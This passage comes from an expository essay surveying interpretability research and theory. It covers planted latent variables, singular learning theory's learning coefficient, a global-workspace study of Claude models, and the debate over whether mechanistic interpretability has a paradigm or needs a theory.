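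Nobody can write down the process that generates real language, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to ordinary text. While one language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one switched to a neighbour after about 20 tokens on average. A smaller model trained on 400,000 of these documents learned to track the variable, with an R² of 0.49 against the beliefs of an ideal observer.

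A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the tracking therefore came from detecting the current direction, not from having learned the ring. The modest difference between the models disappeared, as expected, in the text before the variable's first move, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

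Jerpelea then asked whether the model had arranged the eight directions in a ring. A first plot showed a clean ring, but it was partly an artefact, because each average included activity left over from neighbouring states. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first move, the ring disappeared from the main plot but remained in a less prominent plane, where it accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between the eight averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best, while in the control model it ranked in the middle. This could explain why a model arranges the days of the week in calendar order, which the theory of superposition could not. The order would come from the way one day follows another in text. So far the evidence comes from one small model and one planted variable.

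### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is about the order in which a network learns things. Classical statistics assumes that the loss around the best weights rises in every direction, like the sides of a bowl. In a neural network many different weights can give the same output, so there are also flat valleys. The learning coefficient measures this flatness. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the definition. If V(ε) is the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

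V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a positive whole number.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. For two weights with loss u² + w², the region is a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is instead u²w², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and λ falls to 1/2, with m = 2. When λ is lower, a larger share of nearby weights do almost equally well, and in this theory the solution is considered simpler.

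Suppose a learner follows Bayes' rule after seeing n examples. It favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss in that region. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one with a loss of 0.45 and λ = 40. The complex solution saves 0.05n and costs an extra 30 log n. At 1,000 examples the saving is 50 and the cost 207, so the learner prefers the simple solution. At 10,000 the saving is 500 and the cost 276. The preference switches at about 5,100 examples, and it switches abruptly. The theory therefore predicts that learning can go in stages, with sudden transitions between solutions that differ in kind.

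The evidence is weaker for ordinary training, which is not Bayesian because it adjusts one set of weights step by step. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to model training as an idealized Bayesian process and test the resulting predictions on real networks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used estimates of the coefficient to divide the training of small language models into stages, and tracked how the models' behaviour and internal structure developed over those stages. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to stages in ordinary training is still a conjecture.

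Even if the conjecture is right, the theory is much less specific than belief-state geometry. Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, and have to choose how far to sample. Because they compute λ from a network that already exists, it helps them find a transition but doesn't tell them beforehand what the network will learn there. Grokking is also a reason for caution, because a mechanism had been growing smoothly before accuracy suddenly jumped.

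### A workspace borrowed from neuroscience

The latest theory borrowed from neuroscience is global workspace theory, which concerns conscious access. In this theory, many specialized processors in the brain work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. The workspace has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it. In the brain, the broadcast depends on signals that travel back and forth in loops.

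Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the activation vector at that layer and h_final is the one at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The derivative records how a small change in h alters the final activations. They averaged over a thousand prompts, to separate a general readiness to say a word from its use in one context. Applying the model's usual output step to Jh then gives a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

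These word directions outnumber the activation's dimensions, but only a few are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of activations that combine a few of these directions. They tested it for five properties associated with conscious access: a person can report the contents of conscious access, summon them deliberately, reason with them and use them for many purposes, and they make up a small part of all processing. In Anthropic's summary, once the direction for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

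The account also led to a falsifiable prediction. If the model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also change its behavior when it is not interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues report that the training did improve this behavior, and that removing the implanted representations largely undid the improvement.

Global workspace theory supplied a list of functions to look for, which was evidently useful, but these experiments do not test its account of how brains work. Gurnee and colleagues searched for directions that dispose the model to say things, so the first property was built into the method and only the other four are evidence. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token. The researchers concede that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors, that the broadcast happens in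 one forward pass instead of in loops, and that they cannot tell whether its competition resembles the sudden "ignition" in the brain. Under a theory of the brain that defines the workspace by its loops, the transformer would not have one.

Anthropic invited comments from outsiders, among them Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, and some of their questions led to new work on the report. The question in their title goes beyond the report, which takes no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result neither demonstrates nor rules out such experience.

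### Does the field have a theory, and does it need one?

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of mind through artificial networks). People often call the field pre-paradigmatic, Thomas Kuhn's term for a field that has not yet agreed on its basic concepts and methods. But researchers who look for the inputs that most excite a unit are doing what Hubel and Wiesel did, blocking part of a network is a lesion experiment, and sparse coding came from work on vision. In Sharkey's account, the discovery of polysemantic neurons caused a first crisis, which superposition and sparse autoencoders resolved. A second began around 2025, because nobody could say what a feature is or why features have the geometry they do.

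Sharkey's proposed solution is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. The parts must add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and only a few should be active on any one input. A feature is then any property of the input that activates one of these parts. Because the parts must sum to the original weights, the method, unlike an autoencoder, cannot produce an unlimited number of them. Adam Shai, who worked on the belief-state research, replied that this looked like the old approach with parameters in place of activations. Sharkey answered that he had not claimed a new paradigm, and that the method was not yet robust enough to show that it works at scale.

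*mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the opposing view, that researchers may lack the concepts to understand what they see. It gives the example of someone who studies a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is presumably entropy, and the person lacks the theory of thermodynamics. The essay also cites a thought experiment about microprocessors, in which lesions fail to reveal how a chip works even though engineers understand it completely.

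Much of this disagreement is about what "paradigm" means. Sharkey calls his claim subjective and allows that interpretability might well be pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. A field can also inherit a paradigm of methods and still have no theory like the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

Others doubt that the field should wait for a theory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, as described by its critic in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues for moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that researchers judge by results on safety-relevant tasks. The critic replies that interpretability then has to compete with methods that never look inside the model and have none of its overhead, so only work that outperforms them will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The critic is right about the incentive, but a probe that detects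 harmful prompts is useful today even if nobody can define a feature, and the pragmatic case is persuasive for work of that kind. It is less persuasive for models that do not exist yet, because past results are no guide to them unless someone knows why those results held.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of how networks train, not of what their internals mean. They call it learning mechanics. Like physics, it would use simple solvable cases, limits such as infinitely wide networks, and laws for aggregate quantities. Its best practical result so far is a way to choose the learning rate, the size of each training step. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that it stays nearly constant, which lets engineers tune a small, cheap model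 and use the same learning rate in a large one.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They liken this division to Marr's three levels. Learning mechanics will not describe the knowledge stored in a network. They also admit that no theory can yet predict, across realistic settings, the exponents with which loss falls as models grow. The derivation from superposition, which gives an exponent of 1 for large models, would have to predict the exponents across those settings to meet that standard. They answer the objection that decades of work have not produced a theory by arguing that the systems worth explaining are recent and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop.

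### Networks and brains as objects of theory

Simon and colleagues are optimistic largely because researchers know a network's architecture, data, objective and the rule that updates its weights, and can record every weight, activation and gradient. Hodgkin and Huxley had to infer their equations from currents, while a network's equations of motion are given. Researchers can also intervene exactly. Nanda and colleagues could delete five frequencies and nothing else, whereas the light that excites a rat's dopamine neurons also makes them fire for longer than they naturally would. Because the training objective is known, nobody has to guess what a language model was optimized to do, which has been a problem for efficient coding since 1961.

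Simon and colleagues write that what remains is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". A page of equations describes the few kinds of channel in a membrane, but much of what a language model has learned may have no short description. They give the example of a function that tells dogs from cats in a photograph, which people invented deep learning to find because nobody could write it down.

Developers also replace their models every few months. The constants measured in squid axons in 1952 are still correct for squid axons, but the five frequencies belong to one trained network, and repeating the same training could produce others. A lasting theory will have to describe what recurs across models. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different architectures, and even networks trained on images and on text, represent things more similarly as they improve, though how similar they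 look depends on the measure. They suspect that the common cause is the structure of the data. Modular addition and hidden Markov models are consistent with this, but in both cases the researcher wrote the rule that generated the data and could calculate what a good network should contain. Nobody can write such a rule for English, and Jerpelea's method supplies only one planted variable at a time.
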